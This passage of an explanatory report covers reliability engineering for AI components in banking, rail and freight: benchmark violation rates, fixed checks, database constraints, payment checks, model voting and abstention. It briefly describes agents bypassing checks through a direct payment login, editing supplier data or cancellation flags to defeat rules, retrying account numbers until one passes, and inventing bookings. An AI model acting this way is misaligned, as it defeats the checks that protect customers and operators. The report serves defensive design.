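The researchers checked the airline runs for four kinds of violation: unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and giving in to customers who tried to get around the rules. Newer models broke far fewer rules overall, but wrong amounts remained the most common violation across all the models. These errors, which include refunding more than the customer had paid and charging the wrong fee, are the most relevant to banks.

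GPT-4o also judged the violations, and the researchers leave human checks of its judgements for future work. GPT-4o is older than several of the models it assessed and can make arithmetic mistakes, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain. The broad decline in violations from Claude 3 Haiku to the newer models is probably real, since it is far too large for occasional misjudgements to explain.

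None of these figures can support a claim that failures are rare. Even a perfect record on 26 tasks would show only that the failure rate is below about 11%, and that would require the tasks to be a random sample of real use, which they are not. The researchers also tried only one set-up of tools and instructions for each benchmark, and they warn that agents may be less consistent at higher temperatures.

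The newest models in the study date from April and May 2026. They were more accurate than the models they replaced, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Princeton had not yet evaluated Claude Opus 4.8. A company that plans to use a later model can run the same kind of test on its own work. If it picks 200 past emails at random and runs the agent five times on each, the 1,000 results are enough to find the emails that the agent handles differently from one run to the next, but the sample size for the failure rate is still 200.

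## Putting fixed checks between the model and the operation

A component that fails too often for its task may still be usable if something else stops most of its failures before they take effect. In a propose-and-check design, the learned component only suggests an action, such as assigning a platform or making a payment, and conventional code allows or blocks it. The code applies fixed checks, which are rules that accept or reject an output the same way every time.

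*Safety*, another chapter of the Carnegie Mellon textbook, explains the idea with an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas at a set pressure can prevent the explosion even if the walls are thin. Retraining a payment model is like thickening the walls, because it reduces the number of errors, but each remaining error still moves money.

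The design works only if no action can bypass the check. An agent that sends payments through a checking program but also has a login to the bank's ordinary payment screen can pay without any check. The component must also be unable to change the data the rules rely on. If it can edit the supplier list, it can make any account pass a comparison with that list.

### Interlockings and runtime filters

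Railways used fixed checks long before machine learning. The interlocking blocks a conflicting route whether the request came from a person, a timetable program or a model.

Refusing a request works well when the train can wait at a signal. A moving train needs a command at every moment, so a check that rejects one command has to supply another. A runtime filter lets safe commands through and replaces unsafe ones.

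Suppose a learned driving program chooses a train's speed, and the train has to stop within 1,000 metres. Its brakes take 2 seconds to respond and then slow it by 0.7 metres per second every second. At a speed of v metres per second, it can stop in time if:

2v + v² ÷ (2 × 0.7) ≤ 1,000

The highest speed that satisfies this is about 36 metres per second, or 130 km/h. If the program outputs a command of 120 km/h, the filter lets it through, but if the command is 150, the filter substitutes 130. The filter repeats the calculation several times a second, and the permitted speed falls as the train approaches the stopping point. The train can therefore always reach a safe state, a condition to which a system can return without harm. Automatic train protection applies the same principle to human drivers.

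A filter can be wrong if the figures it receives are wrong. If leaves on the rails reduce the braking rate to 0.5 m/s², a train at 130 km/h needs about 1,370 metres to stop and overshoots by 370. The distance may be wrong too. If a learned obstacle detector supplies it and misses a person on the track, the filter will calculate a speed that is safe only if the track is clear. The National Academies warn that a detector for checking whether a system is still within its intended operating conditions will also make errors if it relies on a learned component.

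A fixed check can replace an unsafe train speed with the nearest safe one, for example by lowering 150 km/h to 130. Payments rarely allow this kind of substitution. The check can't work out the right account number from a wrong one, so it can only reject or hold the payment.

### Letting a solver build the schedule

Rejecting a platform assignment leaves the train without a platform. A solver avoids this by searching only for schedules that satisfy all the rules. DB InfraGO's dispatching assistant uses such a solver, and its learned component only gives the solver a hint. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have given a model more influence, while the solver still enforces the rules.

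Staff at Boston's North Station have to assign many commuter trains to a few platforms for turning around. According to MIT's *A faster way to solve complex planning problems*, this was one motivation for *Learning-Guided Rolling Horizon Optimization for Long-Horizon Flexible Job-Shop Scheduling* (Li, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies the general form of the problem, in which each job consists of several operations in a fixed order and the planner has to choose a machine and a start time for each operation. At a station, the trains would be the jobs and the platforms the machines.

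Such problems are too large to solve all at once, so the planner works in overlapping windows. It might plan the next four hours, carry out the first part, move the window forward and plan again. Much of the new window was already in the old one, so the solver repeats much of its work. Li and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which operations will keep the machine they already have. The planner freezes those assignments, and a conventional solver called CP-SAT works out the rest. To create the training examples, the researchers let the solver replan everything and recorded which assignments stayed the same.

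The solver's NoOverlap rule allows each machine only one operation at a time, including frozen operations. The network can keep two trains assigned to platform 4, but the solver still sets their times, so it will schedule one after the other. The schedule gets worse if the network freezes an assignment that should have changed, and the solver wastes time if the network fails to freeze one that could have stayed.

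Freezing the wrong operations can make a schedule much worse. In a test with 1,600 operations, freezing the first 40% of the overlapping operations without using a model cut solving time by 35% compared with the ordinary method, but made the total delay nearly four times as long. With the trained network, solving took 47% less time and the delay fell by 13%. Both methods produced schedules that obeyed the rules, so the solver's guarantee of a valid schedule does not ensure a short delay.

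The headline 54% reduction in solving time comes from a test with 800 operations, where the time fell from 348 to 160 seconds and the schedule became about 4% shorter. The paper's results are slightly more mixed than MIT's claim that the method outperformed all the alternatives. With 1,200 operations, a slower version of the ordinary method produced a marginally shorter schedule, though it took 1,099 seconds instead of 259. A fully learned scheduler took 10 seconds, but its schedule was about 4% longer.

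Li and colleagues also tried giving the solver the old assignments as hints. With 800 operations this took 278 seconds, considerably longer than freezing them. But the solver can discard a bad hint, unlike a frozen assignment, so an operator may find hints worth the extra time for live dispatching.

The main tests used randomly generated problems with no hard deadlines, so the solver could always delay an operation to make room for another. At a real station, a train may have to leave by a certain time, and freezing the wrong assignment could make a valid schedule impossible. The planner would then have to unfreeze some assignments and try again. The solver may also run out of time before it finds any schedule.

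A valid plan can still fail when a train runs late. Li and colleagues tested their method with uncertain durations and added a rule for carrying out the plan. No operation starts until its machine is free and the previous operation in the same job has finished. A railway's signalling system holds a late train in much the same way.

Researchers from MIT and the automation company Symbotic have applied a similar division of labour to warehouse robots in *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026). A learned policy ranks the robots, and a conventional planner finds their paths in that order, making each path avoid those already planned. A poor ranking can cause congestion or leave the last robots without a path, but the planner still enforces the rule against collisions. MIT's *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running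 smoothly* reports about 25% more deliveries per robot than with other methods. This result comes from simulations in research funded by Symbotic, and the system is still far from real use.

### Rejecting the second train on platform 4

A scheduling tool without a solver can still stop a double booking when it stores the assignment. Two intervals overlap if each starts before the other ends. The two bookings for platform 4, 08:14 to 08:20 and 08:17 to 08:25, overlap because 08:14 is before 08:25 and 08:17 is before 08:20.

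PostgreSQL, a widely used database, lets an engineer attach this test to the table of assignments as an exclusion constraint:

`EXCLUDE USING gist (platform WITH =, occupied WITH &&)`

The equals sign compares the platforms, and `&&` tests whether the periods overlap. If both conditions hold for a new row and an existing one, the database rejects the new row with an error. PostgreSQL 18 adds a shorter form, `WITHOUT OVERLAPS`, for table keys. canmydb's *Exclusion Constraints*, an unsigned comparison of databases, lists no equivalent in MySQL, MariaDB, Oracle or SQL Server. Developers using those databases can instead write a trigger, a small program that the database runs whenever a row changes.

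The engineer also must decide whether one train may arrive in the minute another leaves. Django's *PostgreSQL specific database constraints*, part of the manual for a web development toolkit, notes that intervals most often include their start and exclude their end, so a train booked until 08:20 doesn't conflict with one booked from 08:20. That works for meeting rooms, but trains need a gap between them. The database consultancy CYBERTEC shows a constraint that adds a one-hour buffer to car reservations, and a railway could add three minutes in the same way. Adding three minutes to both ends of every booking would require a six-minute gap between trains.

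Many developers write the check in the scheduling tool instead. The tool looks for a conflicting booking and, if it finds none, writes the new one. This allows the race condition described earlier:

| Step | Request for the first train | Request for the second train |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds platform 4 free | |
| 2 | | Finds platform 4 free |
| 3 | Writes 08:14 to 08:20 | |
| 4 | | Writes 08:17 to 08:25 |

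Each check was correct when it ran, but the database now holds a double booking. Putting the check and the write into one transaction, a group of database operations that take effect together or not at all, isn't enough by itself to prevent this. PostgreSQL's *Transaction Isolation* explains that at the default setting, Read Committed, a query sees only what other transactions have already committed. The second request's check therefore still misses the first request's uncommitted booking. A trigger that runs the same query can have the same problem.

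*What Serializable isolation really means in PostgreSQL* (2024) illustrates the problem using a rule that at least one doctor must stay on call. Two doctors sign off at the same moment. Each transaction finds the other doctor still on call, so both succeed and nobody is left on call. According to the article, the code looks right and would probably pass review in most places. The stricter Repeatable Read setting doesn't prevent the error either.

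The strictest setting, Serializable, guarantees the same result as running the transactions one at a time, and the database cancels any transaction that would break this guarantee. The exclusion constraint is simpler for the platform rule because it works at every setting. When two bookings conflict, the second write waits for the first transaction to finish and fails if the first booking succeeded. Serializable is more useful for rules that can't be checked by comparing two rows at a time, such as keeping one platform free for emergencies.

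PostgreSQL's *Serialization Failure Handling* explains that the application has to retry a cancelled transaction. It should reread the bookings and ask the model for a new proposal, because the old one relied on data that may no longer be true. After a constraint error, however, the same proposal will fail for as long as the first train keeps the platform, and a frozen model may return platform 4 every time. The tool should remove platform 4 from the options before asking again, and give up after a few attempts.

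### Checks on a payment

The simplest payment check is arithmetic on the account number. International account numbers (IBANs) contain two check digits, chosen so that the whole number, after rearrangement, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. In a simplified version, the account 123456 gets the check digits 76, because 12345676 leaves a remainder of 1. If a component swaps the 3 and the 4, it produces 12435676, which leaves a remainder of 82, so the check rejects it. The method catches any single wrong digit and any swap of two neighbouring digits. A random number has a 1 in 97 chance of passing.

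Check digits show that a number is well formed, but not who owns the account. To check the owner, the payer's bank can send the payee's name and account number to the receiving bank, which replies whether they match, nearly match or do not match. British banks call this Confirmation of Payee, and banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar service since October 2025. This check could catch the payment to the supplier's old account, because that account now belongs to somebody with a different name. It works only if the receiving bank takes part and the payer acts on the reply.

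An amount limit catches large errors. If a component reads £1,250.00 as £125,000, a limit of £50,000 stops the payment. It won't stop a payment of £1,520 for the same invoice. To catch that error, the code can compare the amount with the purchase order, as long as the order came from the purchasing system and not from the component's reading of the invoice.

Duplicate payments need their own check, because the second payment is correct in every field. Before the first attempt, conventional code creates an idempotency key, a label that identifies the debt. It might build the key from the supplier's number, the invoice number and the instalment. The payment system stores the key with the result. If the connection drops and an agent sends the instruction again, the system finds the key and returns the first result instead of paying twice. The database needs a uniqueness constraint on the keys,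 since two simultaneous attempts could otherwise both find the key unused.

If the agent makes a new key for each attempt, the check never finds a duplicate. If the key contains only the supplier and the amount, the check will block next month's rent as a duplicate. With a key based on the debt, the bank in the earlier example could have recognised that the held payment and the resent one were for the same invoice.

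### Checks on a shipment record

The most useful rule for shipment records is that every identifier must exist in the system it should come from. The customer number has to be in the customer database, the collection address in that customer's list of addresses, and the order number in the order system. Conventional code should do these lookups and also create any new reference numbers, because a language model can easily make up a number in the right format.

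An invented customer number may match a real customer by chance. If customer numbers have six digits and the company has used 200,000 of the million possibilities, a random number has a one in five chance of doing so. The code should therefore also check that the details belong together, for example that the order is still open, comes from this customer and covers twelve pallets. It also needs to check that whoever requests a change is allowed to make it, a check missing from the gym's booking software.

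The invented shipment to Rotterdam would pass most of these lookups because the customer, collection address and destination are all real. Only the order is missing, so the booking system has to require evidence of one, such as an order number or an accepted quotation. A price enquiry has neither, so the code would reject the booking.

If customers order by email without order numbers, the company could ask the model to copy the words that place the order and have code confirm that they appear in the email. This would stop a request that the model made up entirely. But if the customer wrote "what would it cost to collect twelve pallets on Thursday", the model could copy "collect twelve pallets on Thursday". The code would find those words in the email and allow the booking, although the customer had only asked for a price.

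### Valid but wrong

A fixed check can't catch a wrong output that breaks no rule. The payee-name check, for instance, compares two fields of the same instruction. Suppose an email contains invoices from two suppliers, and the component takes both the name and the account number from the wrong invoice. The name matches the account and the supplier is on the approved list, so the money goes to a company the customer did not mean to pay.

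Checks also help little when they rely on the same invoice or supplier record as the AI component, as in the earlier case of the supplier's old account.

The hypothetical bank's payment component makes 200 errors a day. Suppose the check digits stop 80 of them, lookups in the supplier list stop 30 and the payee-name check stops another 80. Together, the checks stop 95% of the errors, which leaves 10 a day, or 3,650 a year. The bank can tolerate 12 a year, so its other safeguards still have to reduce the number about 300-fold.

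More rules of the same kind may not help much. If the remaining 10 errors are all valid payments to genuine accounts, even a perfect validity check will stop none of them. The 95% is also uncertain. If the bank measured it on a sample of 200 errors and 10 got through, the true share that gets through could plausibly be from 2.4% to 9%, or 5 to 18 errors a day.

Retries can turn an invalid output into a valid but wrong one. Suppose an agent tries a random account number each time the previous one fails the check. Each attempt has a 1 in 97 chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is about 10%. A bank can prevent this by letting the agent reread the invoice once and holding the payment if the number fails again.

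### Errors in the rules

The people who write the rules can get them wrong. *Safety* notes that accidents can still happen when software has been formally proven to have certain safety properties, because the engineers may have made a wrong assumption about the environment or left out a requirement. The speed filter with the wrong braking rate would be an example, because its code follows the formula exactly and the train still overshoots.

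PostgreSQL's developers made an error of this kind in the overlap rule itself. According to the commit note reproduced in *Waiting for PostgreSQL 18* (2024), the first version of the new constraint allowed duplicates when the periods were empty, because the database does not count an empty period as overlapping anything, even another empty period. The developers withdrew that version, and Peter Eisentraut committed a revised one in September 2024.

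The same gap could affect a scheduling tool that uses an ordinary exclusion constraint. If the model gives a train the same arrival and departure time, and the interval excludes its end, the interval is empty. The constraint will accept it even if another train occupies the platform. A missing platform number also gets through, because the database doesn't treat a missing value as equal to anything. The table therefore needs two more rules, one requiring a platform and one requiring the departure to be later than the arrival.

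Exceptions to a constraint create further gaps. In an example from Django, a constraint prevents room reservations from overlapping but exempts cancelled ones. A railway needs the same exception, because a cancelled train doesn't use its platform. But if the learned component can mark a train as cancelled, it can switch off the constraint for that train. The cancellation should come from the operational system of record, where a dispatcher or the train company enters it.

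Rules also go out of date, for example when building work shortens a platform. Engineers can test each rule with cases it should reject and cases it should accept, and repeat the tests whenever the station, the bank's products or the database software changes. The textbook chapter also suggests inserting wrong predictions into the live system so that its developers have to design for them, though a bank would be wiser to do this in a test copy.

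### The cost of false rejections

A rule that rejects correct outputs also makes work for staff. The bank's component prepares 199,800 correct payments a day. If the checks wrongly hold 0.5% of these, staff must review 999 good payments as well as the 190 errors, so only about one in six held payments is a real error. At five minutes each, reviewing the held payments takes 99 hours a day, the work of about 13 full-time clerks.

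Many false rejections come from rules that are simpler than the operation. A payee-name check that requires an exact match will reject "Mueller GmbH" when the account is in the name of "Müller GmbH". A looser match accepts both spellings but may also accept a different company with a similar name. On the railway, a rule that allows only one train per platform will reject two short trains that are allowed to share. The engineer can divide platform 4 into sections 4a and 4b, so that each short train books one section and a long train books both.

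Databases also cause some false rejections. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, the Serializable setting can produce errors that would not have occurred if the transactions had run one at a time. When the database runs short of memory for tracking conflicts, it tracks them less precisely and may cancel more transactions. A scheduling tool may therefore have more rejections when disruption makes it busiest, so engineers should test it at peak load.

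The acceptable number of false rejections depends on what an error costs. If holding a good payment costs £5 in staff time, a rule that prevents one £20,000 loss a day breaks even at 4,000 false rejections a day. But that would delay 4,000 good payments, or 2% of the day's traffic. The bank can often do better by applying the strictest rules only to new payees and large amounts.

A check should also hold only the item that fails it. The British flight plan system disconnected itself when it detected a contradiction in one plan. If it had set that plan aside for a person, it could have kept processing the others automatically.

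## Adding redundant models and voting

The hypothetical bank still misroutes 10 payments a day that pass all its fixed checks. A second model might correctly read an invoice that the first one misread. In a voting system, several models answer the same request separately, and a piece of code called the voter accepts the answer that most of them gave. How much this helps depends mainly on how often the models make the same mistake.

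### Two out of three

Suppose three models each fail with probability p, and the vote fails if at least two of them do. Exactly two can fail in three ways, each with probability p²(1 − p), and all three fail with probability p³. Together:

P(vote fails) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If each model fails once in 1,000 demands, the vote fails about 3 times per million demands, compared with 1,000 times for a single model. Voting raises the failure rate if each model is wrong more than half the time. For example, if each model fails 60% of the time, the vote fails 65% of the time.

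The formula assumes that the models fail independently and that the voter never fails. To drop these assumptions, let γ be the share of each model's failures that have a cause common to all three, such as an invoice layout that none of them handles properly. Let v be the probability that the voter itself fails. Then:

P(system fails) = v + (1 − v) × [c + (1 − c)(3q² − 2q³)]

Here c = γp is the probability of a shared failure, and q = (p − c) ÷ (1 − c) is each model's remaining, independent failure probability. The table gives the system's failures per million demands when it uses three models that each fail once in 1,000 demands. If half of the models' failures share a cause, c is 0.0005 and independent failures add less than one system failure per million demands, so the system fails about 500 times per million.

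| Share of failures with a common cause | Voter never fails | Voter fails once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 103 |
| 1% | 13 | 113 |
| 10% | 102 | 202 |
| 50% | 501 | 601 |
| All | 1,000 | 1,100 |

Even if the models share only 1% of their failures, these shared failures outnumber all the coincidental ones that the simple formula counts. Adding more models doesn't remove the shared failures or those of the voter itself.

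The simple formula is too pessimistic when models make different errors. If two of three models misread different digits of an account number, the voter receives three different numbers and can hold the payment. But if two models pick the supplier's old account, they return the same wrong number, and it wins the vote.

Running one model three times is cheaper than using three different models, but it mainly removes errors that vary from run to run. A majority vote over three runs would be wrong only about 0.3% of the time for an email that the model misreads in 3 runs out of 100, but 99.7% of the time for one that it misreads in 97 runs out of 100.

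### The Hull and Leeds study

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos et al., 2026) tested a two-out-of-three vote on a real document-reading task. Three models were given saved web pages from the European Chemicals Agency, and each had to list the official hazard statements for the substance on the page. An answer counted as correct only if the whole list matched the agency's record.

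The researchers used nine substances, including acetone, nicotine and paracetamol, and ran each model ten times on each substance. Three of the 270 calls failed because of server errors. They estimated failure rates with HIP-LLM, which shares evidence between related tasks, and assumed that 80% of real requests would concern substances with several hazard statements.

| | Failures, one statement | Failures, several statements | Estimated failure rate |
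|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | | | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, observed | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The vote was much better than the two weaker models, Gemini and Qwen, but not clearly better than GPT-5-mini alone. When models differ in accuracy, two weaker ones can outvote the best. On the runs with several statements, Gemini failed about 10% of the time and Qwen 43%, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on about 4% of those runs. GPT-5-mini would then have to fail on more than about 8% of such runs before the vote improved on it.

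The calculated range is based on an assumed voter failure rate of one in 1,000 demands. At a failure rate of 5%, the range rises to between 8.3% and 10.8%, which removes most of the advantage over using Gemini alone. The one observed failure also came from the voting procedure. A server error removed Gemini's answer for acetone, and the procedure required the two remaining models to agree. One had left out a statement, so the final list was incomplete.

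The sample is too weak to show whether the vote is more reliable than the best model. The researchers chose the nine substances for convenience, and repeated runs on the same page mostly gave the same result. Qwen's 30 failures came from three substances that it got wrong all ten times, and Gemini's seven came from one substance. Even if the nine pages were a random sample, nine successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 28%. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances instead of runs, the range for GPT-5-mini widened to between 0.4% and 33.5%, and the calculated range for the vote widened to between 4.8% and 40.7%.

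The vote also benefited from luck, because the substance Gemini had difficulty with was not one of the three Qwen had difficulty with. If seven substances had several statements and the failures fell on them at random, the chance of an overlap was three in seven. With an overlap, the vote would have failed about seven more times. The calculation allows for a common cause only as a share of the best model's failures, so it leaves out causes that affect just the two weaker models.

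The models may also have learned some answers in training, because the classifications are public. The instructions prohibited using general chemical knowledge, but nobody could enforce this. The observed vote used the same runs as the calculation, so their rough agreement is a consistency check rather than a successful prediction.

### The Six Sigma Agent

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) makes a much stronger claim for voting. It describes a system from the company Lyzr that divides a task into small steps with answers that can be compared. The system runs each step five times, using several cheap models. It then groups similar answers and picks the largest group. If the vote is too close, it requests more answers, up to 13.

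Voting handles occasional slips well. In one example, the system checks a vendor's invoice against a contract five times. One run adds up a column wrongly, and the other four outvote it. A close vote is also a useful warning that a person should look at the case.

The paper reports that five votes reduce a 5% error rate to 0.11%, and that extending close votes to 13 reduces it to 3.4 errors per million, the target of the Six Sigma quality method in manufacturing. Demonstrating such a rate by testing would require about 880,000 steps without an error. The paper does not report how many steps were tested, and its appendix calculates the rates from the binomial formula, which generalizes 3p² − 2p³ to any number of independent voters. It also reports exactly 3.4 errors per million for all three of its business applications, which would be unlikely if the figures came from real error counts.

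The arithmetic has problems too. For 13 independent voters with a 5% error rate, the binomial formula gives about 1 error per million, not 3.4. The system also normally requests more answers only when fewer than 60% of the votes agree. Three matching wrong answers among the first five would therefore win, and the other eight votes would never take place.

Independence is the paper's first assumption, but Patel and colleagues also provide a formula for correlated errors. They report a correlation of about 0.08 between different model families, on a scale where 0 means no linear association and 1 means that the models fail on exactly the same demands. Their formula then allows:

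0.92 × 0.000001 + 0.08 × 0.05 ≈ 0.004

That is about 4,000 errors per million, more than 1,000 times the headline figure. The paper still states that the system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. This seems to be an algebra mistake, because the paper's expression gives the share of cases in which errors must be independent rather than the correlation the system can tolerate. Solving the same formula for the largest tolerable correlation gives about 0.00005.

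Even 4,000 errors per million would be a twelvefold improvement on 50,000, so voting could be worthwhile. But Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct errors that all the models share. The evidence does not support assuming that such errors are negligible.

The system's voter is another source of risk. It converts answers into numerical representations of their meaning, so that "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as the same answer. But two account numbers that differ by one digit may also have very similar representations, so the voter could count them as the same. Comparing account numbers digit by digit is safer.

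### Independently written programs

Software engineers have tested the independence assumption on N-version programming, which is voting between separately written programs. In the classic experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, and the researchers ran a million tests on each.

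*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) describes the individual versions as extremely reliable. But more than one version failed on the same input far more often than would be expected if their failures were independent. The embedded-systems writer Ganssle quotes the original conclusion that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level".

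Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson explain that they had examined only one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. Their result shows that engineers can't simply multiply the failure rates of separate versions, but it doesn't show that voting is useless.

Programs can fail together even if their developers never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. A blurred invoice, for example, could be hard for three different language models to read. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of three versions of a program has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input, independently of the others, and never fails on an easy one. Each version then fails on 1 in 1,000 inputs on average. On a hard input, the chance that at least two of the three versions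 fail is 3 × 0.1² − 2 × 0.1³ = 2.8%. Over all inputs, the majority vote therefore fails 280 times per million, about 93 times as often as it would if the versions failed at the same average rate but independently across all inputs.

*Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) attributes renewed interest in the method to language models, which make it cheap to produce many versions of a program. These versions aren't necessarily independent. If one model writes all of them, they may well contain the same misinterpretation of the specification.

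### How often language models fail together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one public set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

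*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same pattern in newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two responses in 400 cases. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. When one model was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times its usual rate. The majority vote was wrong in 6.7% of cases, compared with about 2% if their errors had been independent.

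For rare failures, the correlation is roughly the chance that one model fails when another has failed, so it works much like γ. The example in which half of the failures share a cause is therefore realistic for current models. It is still an extrapolation, because Hossain and colleagues measured models that failed on about one case in 12, and failures that happen once in 1,000 demands may overlap more often or less often.

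Larger panels do not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. To express the overlap between them, he used a standard formula for the effective number of votes:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 provide about 2.2 effective votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. The panel scored 72.0%, against 71.8% for its best member. On another dataset it scored 77.7%, below the best member's 84.2%.

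These questions are more ambiguous than most invoices. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and on some questions those people disagreed widely. But the nine models still provided only about 2.7 effective votes on the questions where at least 80% of the people agreed.

Models' errors also overlap in tasks closer to the work of banks and freight companies. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested everyday calculations and found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between the results of different models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 questions. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

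Choosing models from different companies may not reduce shared errors. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as three models from Google did. Varying the instructions may not help either. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that giving each run of a model a different reasoning strategy failed to improve voting in competition mathematics.

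Combining strong and weak models can produce more varied errors. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models, which anyone can download. But a vote among six leading models and five small ones was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for a vote among GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed group did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

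An operator can also measure how different two models are before buying them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) used a compression program to look for shared patterns in texts from 38 models, then counted how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on ten other tests. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the least similar 0.086. Comparing the texts by meaning did not show this pattern. The method could help shortlist models, but even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance.

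### When another model is worth buying

If a fraction γ of a model's failures have a cause common to all the models, voting can reduce the failure rate by at most a factor of 1/γ. That limit is 2 when half of the failures are shared and about 12 when 8% are. The bank needs a 300-fold reduction in the errors that remain after its fixed checks, so the shared fraction would have to be below about 0.3%, far lower than the correlations researchers have measured between language models.

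The second model may still pay for itself. If it prevents 5 of the remaining 10 misrouted payments a day, and each unrecovered payment costs £20,000, it saves up to £100,000 a day. The bank can justify the model's cost this way without claiming that the errors are independent.

Two models are often enough when the operation can wait. A bank, for example, can compare their answers and hold the payment if they differ, so an error gets through only when both models give the same wrong answer. Suppose each model gets one payment in 1,000 wrong, and in half of those cases the other model gives the same wrong answer. Out of 200,000 payments a day, the bank would hold about 200 and miss about 100 errors. A third model would do little about those 100 errors. It is more useful in live dispatching, where someone needs an answer immediately and a majority can settle a disagreement.

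The extra model also has to be reasonably accurate. If it fails as often as Qwen did on the longer hazard lists, it will disagree with 43% of correct answers. Voting relies on correct models giving the same answer, but three scheduling models may propose different timetables that all work. A solver or a fixed check can test those timetables directly.

An operator can estimate the shared fraction from its own past errors. If the bank has records of 200 misread invoices, it can run the candidate model on them and count how often the model returns the same wrong account. If the model does so 120 times, it would have caught at most 80 of the errors, and the shared fraction is about 60%. This figure may be too low, because the bank's records contain only errors that somebody noticed. The bank should repeat the test whenever either model changes.

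Adding a different source of information is often more useful than adding a different model. For example, a supplier record that staff have confirmed by telephone can expose an outdated account number on an invoice, which every model would probably copy.

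## Deciding which cases go to a person

A bank can hold a payment when two models disagree about it, but it can also use a single model's confidence score. The component acts only when its score is above a threshold and refers every other case to a person. Engineers call this abstention. It may help with the 10 misrouted payments a day that pass all the fixed checks, because some of them may have low scores, for instance when the invoice showed two account numbers.

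Coverage is the share of cases that the component handles automatically, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) calls such an error a "silent" failure. A stricter threshold usually lowers both coverage and selective risk.

### Choosing the threshold

To choose a threshold, an operator needs past cases with known right answers and a confidence score for each. Suppose a freight company has checked 2,500 bookings that a model made from emails. Of these, 2,000 score above 0.9, and 5 of those are wrong. A threshold of 0.9 then gives 80% coverage and a measured error rate of 0.25%. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, 5 errors in 2,000 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.53%, so the company should plan for that figure.

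If the company tries dozens of thresholds and keeps the best one, it may pick one that looks good by luck. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a method that accounts for this. It sorts the labelled cases by confidence, tries a threshold in the middle and calculates the highest true error rate that is plausible given the number of errors observed. If that rate is below the operator's limit, the method tries a looser threshold, and otherwise a stricter one. With 5,000 labelled cases it takes 13 steps, and it divides the permitted risk of a false guarantee among them.

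The method was tested on a neural network that sorts small pictures into ten categories and gets about 6.5% of them wrong. Each threshold was chosen using about 5,000 pictures and checked on another 5,000. The test allowed a 0.1% chance that a guarantee would be false.

| Limit on the error rate | Pictures handled automatically | Error rate among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% |
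| 3% | 89.7% | 2.61% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% |
| None | 100% | about 6.5% |

Referring about a fifth of the pictures to a person cut the error rate to a seventh of what it was. The trade-off may be better or worse for invoices, because it depends on how well the scores rank the answers, not on the scores' absolute values.

An operator can fix the error rate and refer as few cases as possible, or fix the share of cases it refers and accept the resulting error rate. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) treats these as two separate problems. Suppose a bank has enough staff to review 2,000 payments a day, and a new invoice layout pushes 6,000 below the usual confidence threshold. If the threshold is fixed, the reviewers receive three times as many cases as they can check. If the share is fixed, they receive 2,000 and the component pays the other 4,000 without review.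 The bank may prefer to hold those 4,000 until the next day if it can tolerate the delay.

### Conformal prediction

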